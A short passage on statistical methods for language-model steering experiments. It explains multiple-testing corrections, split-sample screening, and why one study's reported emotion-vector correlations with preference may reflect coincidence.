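A steering effect can be a false positive even if it grows steadily with steering strength and reverses when the sign flips. A direction that happens to favour the target answers on one particular set of items will produce the same pattern on those items. Only a test on new items can show that the match was a coincidence.

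The simplest correction divides the 5 per cent significance level by the number of tests, so each of 20 directions has to pass at 0.25 per cent. This is strict when the directions resemble each other, as emotion vectors do. Researchers can instead screen all the directions on half the items and test only the best one on the other half, at the full 5 per cent level. In either case, they should report how many directions, layers and strengths they tried, including those that had no effect.

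Multiple testing matters less when most of the vectors tested pass. Hong found that 139 of the 171 emotion vectors had activations whose correlation with preference was above 0.3 or below -0.3. With 64 activities, about three would do so by chance. But Hong's test required only five vectors to pass, and emotion vectors resemble each other, so a single coincidence could have made several pass together.
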